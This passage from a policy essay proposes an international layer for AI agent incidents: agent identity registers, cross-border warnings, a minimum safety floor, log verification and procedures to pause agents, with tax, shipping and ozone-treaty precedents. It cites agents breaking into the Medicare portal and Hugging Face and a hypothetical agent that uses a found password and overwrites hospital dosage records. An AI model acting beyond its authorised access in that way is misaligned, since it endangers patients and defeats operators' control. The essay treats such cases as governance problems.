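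## The four tasks of a minimum coordination layer

A minimum coordination layer would have four tasks: tracing an AI agent to a responsible person, warning the countries it has affected, maintaining common minimum safeguards for the most dangerous systems, and helping other countries to stop an agent and secure the evidence. The first three deal with harm that countries can't control separately. The fourth matters because tracing and warning achieve little if the agent keeps running and its records disappear. Safety research isn't on the list because governments can share its cost one project at a time, without a permanent arrangement.

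To carry out these tasks, each country would need an office that can be reached at any hour and laws that let it act on behalf of foreign victims. None of the tasks requires a world AI agency.

### Tracing an agent to a responsible person

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI visits the user because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Each company's AI denies responsibility, and some of the agents no longer exist.

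Arbel and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another by grouping together those that pursue the same goals. They think the law will need both, because people can't supervise everything their agents do and courts should also be able to penalise the agents themselves. To show why courts would need to tell agents apart, they give the example of twins, one of whom is blamed whenever either misbehaves. The punishment won't change the other twin's behaviour if she doesn't care about her sister.

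Their solution is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would work as follows:

1. A person founds the A-corp and gives their identity to a public register.
2. An AI manager receives a private key, a secret code for signing instructions. The register publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature without learning the secret.
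3. The manager issues tokens with limited powers to other agents. One token might allow purchases of up to $100, and another might only allow an agent to look at settings.
4. A bank or supplier checks the token against the register before it accepts an instruction. Web browsers already do something similar, in a fraction of a second, when they connect to a secure website.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the token back to the private key, the A-corp and its owner.

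The Argentine bill's automated company has a human administrator and a public file, but the bill doesn't give its agents keys that a foreign bank could check. Arbel and colleagues would limit the owners' liability to their stake in the company, so an A-corp, like the Argentine company, could have too little money to pay its victims. They point out that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and they would accept stricter liability if experience showed it was needed.

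The A-corp is supposed to produce thick identity without anyone looking inside the AI. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, so a manager would share control only with agents whose goals it trusted. A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt. There is no evidence yet for this prediction about how future AI systems will respond to incentives. Countries can leave the A-corp aside for now, since a hospital with damaged records needs the name of a person or company, which thin identity provides.

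A bigger difficulty is that an agent breaking into a hospital's computers won't present its credential. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary checks fail when the victim never chose to deal with the agent, when the agent lies, or when the other party prefers not to know. They therefore want the law to require agents to carry credentials and businesses to check them. The most useful businesses to bind would be those that rent out servers. The hospital's logs may show which machine the attack came from. The machine's owner would then know which credential the customer used, and the register would show who is behind it.

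Some of the technical parts exist. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes a project on agent identity that the US standards agency NIST began in 2026, and Google's April 2025 protocol for agents that work together, which gives each agent an "Agent Card" listing what it can do and how others should verify it. But when one agent passes a task to another, the protocol doesn't yet create a reliable record of who is accountable. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this the "problem of many hands". Countries could reduce it by holding whoever rented the machine liable first and letting them recover the money from others in the chain.

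Credentials can also be stolen. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that a data breach at Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 AI agent accounts, exposed 1.5 million access tokens. A thief who used one would leave a trail leading to the token's innocent owner. A register therefore needs a fast way to cancel tokens, and a trail should be grounds for an investigation but not proof of guilt.

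Countries have yet to agree on which registers to trust. Arbel and his co-authors suggest that countries recognise each other's A-corps that meet minimum standards, and expect other countries to follow if large ones act first. The world would not need a single register if national registers answered urgent questions in a common format. Owners could also keep their privacy in ordinary dealings. A register could confirm that an A-corp is valid and disclose its owner only to an investigator with legal grounds to ask, much as a shop can check that a credit card is valid while only the bank knows the customer's details.

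### Warning the affected countries

A company that discovers an incident should be able to send one report to its own government and rely on that government to warn other governments. The deadlines below are illustrative, but they show what each party would have to do.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | What the message contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | The developer or operator tells its own government | 24 hours after it has good reason to suspect an incident | The system affected, the time, and whether the agent is still active |
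| Warning | That government tells the affected country | 24 hours after the report | The same facts, with technical details for finding the intruder |
| Reply | The affected country confirms that the right people have the warning | 24 hours after the warning | What it has found, and any request for records |
| Full account | The company tells both governments | 30 days after the first report | The cause, other possible victims and repairs |

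Under these deadlines, an Australian official would have learned of the Medicare break-in by about 14 August instead of 11 September. Learning of it any earlier would have required better monitoring by OpenAI.

The hardest choice is what companies must report. OpenAI could reasonably have kept quiet about Medicare if companies had to report only serious damage, but officials would soon stop reading the reports if they covered every odd action by an agent. A sensible rule would cover any unauthorised access to a system in another country, even if it did no visible damage, because the country that owns the system can judge how much the access matters better than the company. Companies would need to telephone if an agent was still active or had reached a hospital or power grid.

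Governments have agreed on such duties before. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, they adopted a convention that requires a country to warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. Under the international health rules revised in 2005, after SARS, a country that assesses an outbreak as a possible international emergency must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of that assessment.

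Existing duties to report AI incidents mostly don't extend to informing other countries. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, for reports to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. Neither gives countries such as Australia or Argentina a right to be told about an attack on their own systems.

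The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a bilateral warning channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for incidents. China's State Council also announced the dialogue and the channel but called the technology AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese statement said "in" November.

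On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

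The presidents discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the two countries' 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which the other accounts of the summit don't mention. The Chinese government's summary promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump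 as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

Whether the promised exchange took place therefore depends on what counts as an exchange. The leaders discussed AI in an hour-long meeting at which Trump also raised Iran and farm exports, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But the reports don't describe a separate session of the dialogue or a working channel. Even a working channel would connect only two governments, so if an American AI agent broke into another Australian website, Australia would still depend on the company's goodwill.

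### A common floor for the most dangerous systems

A common floor should apply only to systems that can do serious damage abroad, so countries need a clear rule for identifying them. Computing power is the easiest measure to use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But as software becomes more efficient, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power. A better rule would use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones the floor covers.

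The second trigger would be autonomy. A modest model can do a lot of harm if its operator lets it run code on outside systems, spend large sums or start copies of itself without approval. The floor would apply to a company that gives an agent such powers, even if the underlying model was unremarkable, but not to one that only uses AI to draft letters.

The floor could then require five things of the companies it covers:

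- They test the model's ability to break into computers, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control before they connect it to the internet.
- They isolate risky tests from outside systems.
- They watch agents in real time, and the person on duty must stop a run that triggers a serious alarm before working out the cause.
- They keep records of what each agent did for at least a year.
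- They name a responsible person and have insurance or assets in proportion to the damage the agent could do.

These rules have to apply during development as well as after release, because the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare both happened during tests. The rule about alarms is there because OpenAI decided in June to let a test continue after an alert.

Tomašev and colleagues propose stronger isolation for markets where agents trade with each other. Agents would reach outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check their transactions and messages before they affected the real world. That would prevent many accidents but remove much of the reason for using an agent. A common floor could reserve human approval for a short list of actions, such as changing medical records. No single safeguard is enough, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that several layers protect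 well only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

### How a weak floor can be worse than none

Governments that can't agree on a strict floor could reduce safety by adopting a weak one with the aim of improving it later, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*.

Their model has a regulator and two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and an application company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue, the developer chooses how safe to make the system, and the application company can make it safer. Either company can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

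In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and each additional improvement costs more than the last. Let x be the level of safety that the developer reaches and y the level of the finished product. Suppose that revenue is 4y and, to keep the example short, that the companies have already agreed to split it equally. With simple costs, the profits are

developer: 2y − x²

application company: 2y − (y − x)².

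Without regulation, each company adds only 1 to the product's safety, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 2. The table shows the effects of different safety floors, calculated by putting invented figures into the paper's formulas.

| Floor | Developer's level | Finished product | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
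|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the application company only | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.4 for the application company only | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 1.2 for the developer only | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 for the developer and 2.4 for the application company | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The floor of 1.8 makes the product less safe than no floor. The developer knows that the application company must reach 1.8, so it can stop spending on safety and leave it all to its partner. The application company accepts this because a small profit is better than none, but it has no reason to go beyond the minimum. In this example, any floor between 1.5 and 2 for the application company alone has the same effect. A floor below 1.5 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far.

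With a floor for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each company gains from the other's work on safety but would do too little of its own, and the floor commits them both to doing more. In another of the paper's examples, with one developer and three application companies, a floor for the application companies alone makes two of the three products less safe, and adding a floor for the developer removes the problem.

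These results are theoretical, and the model reduces safety to a single number. A weak floor can backfire only if the developer already does some safety work voluntarily, because otherwise it has nothing to cut. In the model, developers do this work because customers pay for it. Customers may pay for an agent that protects their own data, but few will pay extra for one that avoids harming a foreign hospital. A weak floor is therefore more likely to backfire for safeguards that protect customers than for those that protect only strangers.

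Two lessons from the model still apply to a common floor. Governments shouldn't set it slightly below what developers and their customers already achieve together, because a floor in that range lets developers safely do less. They also shouldn't apply it only to the companies that run agents. If Argentina imposed safeguards on its automated companies while California imposed none on the developers whose models they use, the developers could leave the work to small companies that are less able to do it. The agreement therefore has to include the countries where the main developers are based.

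### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Countries will want proof that others are following the minimum rules, but neither companies nor governments will open their most valuable models to foreign inspectors. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list the dangers of joint work. It could help a rival build more capable AI, reveal sensitive information such as the questions in a test on biological weapons, or let someone hide a flaw in shared equipment. They conclude that research on verification methods and common protocols is probably among the safer kinds of cooperation. They compare only the risks, so this doesn't show that these areas are also the most valuable.

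During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly unarmed observation planes with agreed sensors over each other's territory. The observed country could inspect the plane first or insist on supplying its own. Similarly, a country that hosts an AI developer could supply the computers for a test, and foreign experts could inspect them beforehand. The experts would learn whether the model passed without receiving a copy of it. Such arrangements last only as long as governments want them. The United States left Open Skies in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021.

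Companies can also keep their logs private until an incident and still prove that they haven't altered them. Every hour, a company could run that hour's log through a mathematical function that produces a short code, and send only the code to an inspector. The inspector can't reconstruct the log from the code, but if the company later changed a single entry, the two would no longer match. After an incident, the company would hand over the log for the relevant hour and the inspector would check it against the code. A match doesn't prove that the original log was complete, so inspectors would also have to compare the logs with the computing power the company used.

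For routine checks, inspectors only need a sample. If a company breaks a rule in a fraction f of its runs and an inspector examines n runs at random, the probability of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the company breaks the rule in 2% of runs, a sample of 150 runs has a 95% chance of revealing it. If the company breaks it in only 0.1% of runs, that chance falls to 14%. Because sampling can catch habitual carelessness but will probably miss a rare, disastrous lapse, the minimum coordination layer also needs alarms and incident reports.

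National inspectors could keep doing the work if they used common methods and let foreign colleagues observe tests of the most capable models. Governments would still have to agree on the tests, what counts as a pass and who may observe.

### Stopping an agent and securing the evidence

Agents can disappear quickly. The agents in the story about the home network had shut down months before the FBI arrived, and many businesses delete server logs after a few weeks. A country with a damaged hospital therefore needs someone in the country with the servers to preserve the evidence and, if the attack is continuing, to pause the agent.

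Without an agreement, the host has too little reason to respond. Suppose an agent may be doing damage of 500,000 a day, and that pausing the wrong agent would cost its operator 20,000 a day. If p is the probability that the agent is responsible, a pause is worthwhile for the two countries together when

p × 500,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000,

which is true once p is above about 4%. But suppose the host country bears only 1% of the damage and all of the cost of a mistake. It compares p × 5,000 with (1 − p) × 20,000 and waits until it is 80% sure. By then the agent may have finished or moved.

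A joint procedure could separate the request to preserve records from the request to pause the agent. Preserving records does little harm, so the host country would order it within hours on modest evidence. The server's owner would copy the logs and the agent's memory before shutting anything down, since a sudden stop could destroy evidence. Pausing the agent would require better evidence and would last perhaps 72 hours unless a court in the host country extended it. Meanwhile, the country of registration would cancel the agent's tokens so that copies on other machines could no longer use services that check those tokens.

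Governments could abuse such a procedure. An authoritarian state might claim that an agent helping journalists was attacking its computers, or a country might try to interrupt a foreign competitor. The host should therefore keep the final decision and publish the number of requests it receives from each country. It could also limit the procedure to a short list of harms, such as unauthorised access and damage to essential services, and require any country that makes a reckless request to compensate the operator.

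Much of the machinery already exists for ordinary computer crime. About 80 countries, including Argentina, Norway, Portugal and the United States, belong to the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime. Each must run a round-the-clock contact point and can ask another member to have computer data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a convention that would extend a similar network to more countries once 40 have ratified it.

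But these arrangements serve criminal investigations, and Australia's police opened none after the Medicare break-in. Formal requests for evidence often take months. The quickest improvement would be to let the existing contact points handle incidents involving AI agents before anyone has decided whether a crime took place. They would also need the authority to ask for a pause, which the current network was not designed to give them.

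### How far existing bodies go

Several international bodies already deal with AI, but most of them produce principles, research or discussion.

| Body | Tracing agents | Warnings | Common floor | Stopping agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | No | General duty to exchange information | Broad principles | No |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Only marks on content made by AI | Voluntary sharing by companies | Voluntary code | No |
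| Network of AI safety institutes | No | No | Common testing methods | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | No | No | Scientific advice and discussion | No |

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only treaty in the table. It opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan. It takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number by late 2025. Parties to the convention would have to exchange relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research, but it sets no deadline for a warning. It also leaves each country considerable freedom in dealing with private companies, which run most of the agents in question.

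In its October 2023 code of conduct, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, asked AI developers to test their systems, report incidents and share information about risks. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has collected and published companies' descriptions of how they follow the code. This makes their promises easier to compare, but the companies write the descriptions themselves and can stop taking part when they like.

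The network of AI safety institutes comes closest to providing the technical side of a common minimum standard. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, and in 2025 the institutes ran joint tests of AI agents. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member, and the network has no power to set a pass mark or make a company submit a model.

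The UN's bodies have the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026, over American opposition. The panel can help governments agree on which dangers are real, and so decide what the floor should cover. But it only advises and does not prescribe policy, and its yearly reports cannot help in an emergency such as an attack on a hospital.

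These efforts leave gaps even when combined. Ruan compares five sets of rules and guidelines, including the Council of Europe convention and the EU's AI Act, and concludes that an online society of agents that followed all five would still have no way to coordinate them. His result depends on a sociological scheme of 16 institutions that he thinks any society of agents needs, and readers may reject that scheme. But the comparison with the four tasks also shows gaps. None of the four bodies in the table could have told Australia whose agent was in the Medicare portal, or made anyone stop it. The cybercrime network is the better starting point for urgent work, and the institutes for tests.

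### One incident, without the layer and with it

Suppose a company registered in country A sells price comparisons for medicines. It runs an AI agent on rented servers in country B and tells it to collect prices from hospitals. The agent fails to open a price list at a hospital in country C. It finds an old password in a public file and uses it to enter the hospital's purchasing system. While trying to tidy the data there, it overwrites the doses in 300 patients' records.

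Without the layer, nobody notices the trouble until Wednesday, when a pharmacist spots a dangerous dose. The hospital goes back to paper and cancels operations. Its technicians trace the connection to a server in B and write to the business that owns it, which replies that it can't discuss its customers. The police in C aren't sure there has been a crime, because no person decided to attack the hospital. After two weeks C's justice ministry sends a formal request. B answers in the fourth month, but the server business deleted its logs after 30 days. Meanwhile the agent has used the same method at two hospitals in country D, which nobody thought to warn. Even if C learns the company's name, it will find only 10,000 in the company's bank account.

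With the layer, the common floor applies to the company because its agent can act on outside systems without approval. The company therefore had to buy insurance and install monitoring before Monday. The server business also checked the company's credential before renting it the machines. These precautions might have prevented the break-in, but suppose the monitoring missed it and the pharmacist is again the first to notice.

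The hospital calls C's contact point on Wednesday morning, and the contact point sends B the server's address and the time of the connection. B has the server business copy the logs and the agent's memory by the afternoon, and then pauses the agent. The credential leads to A's register, which identifies the company and its owner on Thursday. A cancels the agent's tokens. The logs show that the agent had found passwords for two hospitals in D but not yet used them, so B warns D, and the hospitals change the passwords that evening. B also tells the model's developer, which checks whether other customers' agents have done the same. The hospital claims its costs from the company's insurer.

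The 300 patients' records were wrong in both versions, and a patient could have died before Wednesday. If the company had used a stolen credential, C would have found the wrong owner in the register, although B could still have paused the agent. B's participation matters most, because if B had stayed out of the agreement, C's contact point would have had nobody to call on Wednesday morning, and the agent would have gone on to the hospitals in D.

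## How to make countries join and comply

In the hospital example, country B stopped the agent although the agent had done no harm there. A country in B's position gains little from joining the agreement and may gain more by staying out, because some operators will pay extra for servers where nobody asks for logs or insurance. A minimum coordination layer therefore has to make membership worth more to such a country than the business it would attract as an AI haven.

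### Why the members have to act together

In the ten-country example, a country that dropped the common floor improved its result from 1 to 6.2, because it attracted business worth 6 from the other nine. The nine could deny it that business by barring companies based there from their markets, banks and rented servers. Its result would then be 0.2, so it would do better to keep the floor.

All nine countries have to refuse to deal with the haven. If only one refused, the haven would still attract more than 5 from the other eight, and the country that refused would lose some useful services. Each country would therefore rather let the others refuse.

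Some countries would need a bigger threat to make them stay. The result of 0.2 applies to a country that bears 10% of the harm from its own agents. A country with a home share as small as Argentina's would leave even if it attracted no new business, so the members would have to threaten some of the business it already had.

Starting the agreement is also difficult, because a country that adopts the minimum standards alone loses out to its rivals. An entry threshold removes that risk by binding nobody until enough countries have signed, so a government can sign early without having to pay for safeguards while others wait.

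The threshold should depend on the size of the members' markets as well as their number, since 40 countries with few customers can't exclude anyone effectively. The *Montreal Protocol* (1987), which protects the ozone layer, could take effect only after 11 ratifications, from members that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

The choice of measure also determines who has a veto. If the threshold were two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI, the agreement could probably never take effect without the United States, which had about 75% of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' database. If the threshold were half the world's economic output, other countries could bring the agreement into effect without it.

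### A minimum tax that other countries can collect

The minimum tax that more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021 works even if a tax haven doesn't cooperate. It sets a rate of 15% for corporate groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group earns a profit of €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%, the parent company's own country can collect the missing €10 million as a top-up tax. If that country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. This example leaves out an allowance for staff and buildings in the haven.

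| Situation | The haven collects | Other countries collect |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax | 5 million | Nothing |
| Minimum tax, and the haven stays at 5% | 5 million | 10 million |
| Minimum tax, and the haven adds its own top-up | 15 million | Nothing |
| US-owned group since 2026, and the haven stays at 5% | 5 million | Nothing under the minimum tax, though US law may tax some of the profit |

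Once other countries collect the difference, a low rate no longer saves the company money, so the tax haven may as well collect the extra 10 million itself. Ireland began taxing large corporate groups at 15% in 2024. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at the same rate in 2025.

The United States later refused to let other countries apply the rules to its companies. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied them, but dropped it after the G7 agreed in June to an exemption. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the justification was that American law already taxes companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The 147 members of the OECD's tax group accepted the arrangement on 5 January 2026. RSM, an accounting network, reports that multinational groups from a qualifying country owe no top-up tax to other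 countries for financial years from 2026, and that only the United States qualified when the arrangement was published.

A haven can still charge American companies its own top-up tax. RegFollower, a tax news service, notes that the package keeps these domestic taxes as a primary way to protect public revenue, particularly in developing countries. But the haven now has less reason to do so, because other countries will no longer collect the tax it forgoes. Skadden (2026), another law firm, says the OECD will review the arrangement by 2029, and the OECD could change it then.

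The minimum tax changed policy in Ireland and Bermuda, while the United States was powerful enough to negotiate an exemption. A top-up also works better for tax than for safety. Portugal can collect tax that Argentina didn't collect, and it could make an Argentine company buy insurance that Argentine law doesn't require, but it can't monitor the company's agents in Buenos Aires.

### Port inspections

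A country can enforce safety rules on foreign ships in its ports without relying on the flag state, the country where a ship is registered. Its officers can board a ship, check it against international standards and detain it until the owner repairs any serious defects. They apply the same standards to ships from countries that haven't accepted the treaties, so a flag state can't exempt its shipowners by refusing to sign.

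Regional groups of countries share this work. The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) covers one such group, with 27 active members in Europe and Canada. In 2025 their officers carried out 16,474 inspections, found defects in 60% of them and detained ships in 688 (4.18%). They also banned ships from the region's ports 19 times.

The group ranks each flag by how often its ships were detained over three years. The latest ranking puts 40 flags on a white list, 19 on a grey list and 10 on a black list. Officers detained Norwegian ships in 1.3% of inspections and Cameroonian ships in 32%. A ship with a good record and a white-list flag can go two or three years between inspections, while a high-risk ship faces one about every six months. A good safety record therefore helps a registry attract owners. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the three largest open registries, are all on the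 white list, and Panama has moved up from the grey list.

There is some evidence that inspections make individual ships safer. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. In 874 repeat inspections, officers found 63% fewer defects than at the previous inspection. Some of that fall may be chance, since a ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection will often look better at the next.

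The pressure has not kept standards rising everywhere. The Paris MoU reports that detentions are well above their level before Covid-19. Officers in the Asia-Pacific region made a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. Their detention rate fell but also remains above its pre-pandemic level.

Inspectors also can't board ships that never enter their ports. Shipping Telegraph quotes the heads of the Paris group on the "inherent limitations" of port control against false flags and the shadow fleet, whose tankers pass along European coasts without stopping. A country faces the same difficulty when an AI agent attacks one of its hospitals and the agent's operator has no customers there.

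### Lists that banks act on

The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body that an Argentine official cited in support of the company-law bill, evaluates countries and publishes two lists. Countries on its grey list have serious weaknesses and have promised to fix them. Those on its black list have done too little and aren't cooperating. Grey-listing makes foreign banks more cautious, even though it doesn't forbid any payments, because dealing with a listed country means more checks and a greater risk of trouble with their own regulators.

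Gray-listing can have a large effect on a country's finances. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was listed. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* describes an analysis of bank messages from 2004 to 2014, in which listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

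Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from banks' earlier reactions to a bad evaluation, and found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Countries that left the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Some earlier studies found little or no effect, which Lagarda and Verastegui attribute partly to the use of annual figures, which don't show what happens around the date of the listing.

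These studies show that a government has good reason to satisfy the evaluators, but they don't show that doing so reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results don't measure money laundering. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A country on a similar list for AI might pass a law requiring companies to keep logs but never check whether they do.

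The lists don't affect all countries equally. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies. In 2016 the task force reported that American law made it too easy to hide who owned a company, but it did not put the United States on the grey list.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban and fund

The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out and helped countries join. Members had to stop trading ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers, so staying out became more expensive as others joined.

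The ban exempted outsiders that could show they were following the same controls. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes this as a common arrangement, in which treaties restrict trade with outsiders unless they meet the treaty's requirements. The exemption makes exclusion easier to defend, because members are penalising a lack of safeguards rather than a refusal to sign.

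The treaty gave poorer countries ten more years to comply. From 1990, richer countries also contributed to a fund that covered the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined after the fund was created.

*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that 170 states belonged to the treaty, and every UN member has since joined. The world has phased out about 98% of the chemicals the treaty originally covered. The trade ban and the fund explain only part of this success. It also helped that a small number of companies made most of these chemicals, and that the largest could earn money by selling substitutes.

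Even the Montreal Protocol didn't prevent cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The campaign group EIA notes in its *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) that the reviews that followed found a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions. But the scientists could detect the violation by measuring the air, without needing China's permission.

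### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, combine several of these methods in one proposal. They want countries to create an International AI Organization that would certify "jurisdictions", meaning countries or other places with their own laws, and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. It would work as follows:

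1. Countries agree on minimum standards.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Participating countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from places without a certificate.
4. They may also refuse to export advanced chips and other materials for AI to those places.
5. After some time, a country has to adopt these trade restrictions itself in order to keep its own certificate.

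Under most treaties, a government has to act to punish a country that breaks the rules, and each government hopes another will do it. The last step shifts the effort to governments that want to spare a lax ally, because the restrictions are already in every member's law. Such a government would have to change its own law and could lose its certificate.

Trager and colleagues admit that this makes the agreement harder to start and could also make it collapse faster. If a very large market left, other members would have to restrict trade with it or lose their certificates. Several might leave too.

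Civil aviation already works much like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether another country's regulator meets international standards. If it doesn't, the agency can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties linked to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. The link may not be the cause, since governments may accept trade penalties mainly when they already intend to comply.

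The standards they sketch are for advanced AI. Countries would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations (a tenth of the EU's threshold), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. A common minimum for agents would need different standards, but countries could enforce them with the same certificate.

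Certifying whole countries would put pressure even on a careless company that sells nothing in the country it harms. For example, a careless company in Buenos Aires might sell nothing in Europe, but other companies in the city do. If Argentina's lax supervision put their sales at risk, they would want the government to supervise the careless company properly, and some would move if it didn't. The drawback is that careful companies would lose sales over a failure that wasn't theirs.

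An agent can also involve several countries, and a certificate for Argentina doesn't cover the agent's servers in Norway. Trager and colleagues would require every country in the supply chain to be certified. This closes the loophole, but a business buying an AI service would need to know where the developer trained the model, where the operator is registered and where the servers are.

### Where AI is harder

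Each of the older arrangements has a possible equivalent for AI agents, and each would be weaker.

| Precedent | Possible equivalent for AI agents | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax | The countries where a company sells make it buy the insurance its host doesn't require | A way to supply missing safeguards that money can't replace |
| Port inspections | Businesses that rent out servers check an agent's credential first | A port that every agent has to enter |
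| Money-laundering lists | A public list of countries that don't preserve logs or pause agents when others ask | Banks' long experience of penalties for dealing with the wrong customer |
| Ozone trade ban | Members stop selling chips and AI services to countries without the floor | Traces in the air that reveal cheating |

A ban on imports made with AI from uncertified countries would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer inspecting a shipment of chairs can't tell whether their designer used such AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. A ban covering only AI services themselves would be easier to enforce, and members could ask the banks and server companies that AI agents depend on to check certificates. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own machines could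 still avoid the check.

Compliance is also harder to check than the condition of a ship. Evaluators can read a country's law on AI agents in an afternoon, but they may need months to learn whether anyone enforces it. The Financial Action Task Force tries to address this by assessing 11 outcomes as well as the laws. For AI, evaluators could send each country's contact point ten test requests a year at unannounced times and publish each response time. These tests would give a fair picture of whether the country could help in an emergency, but they would reveal much less about whether companies monitor their agents. Checking that requires inspecting the companies.

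The largest AI powers may refuse to take part, and Trump has already refused to slow AI development. Excluding the United States would hurt the other members more than excluding Argentina would, because they would lose access to leading models and chips. If they exempted the United States without conditions, China would expect the same, and the agreement would then cover neither of the two main sources of advanced AI.

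The tax arrangement suggests a compromise in which members could exempt a country whose own laws require comparable safeguards and review the exemption every few years. To be useful, the exemption would have to depend on results, such as whether American companies warn foreign victims in time. If the United States rejected even that, the other countries could still act together against small havens, but they would have no right to a warning from an American developer.

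### What poorer countries would get

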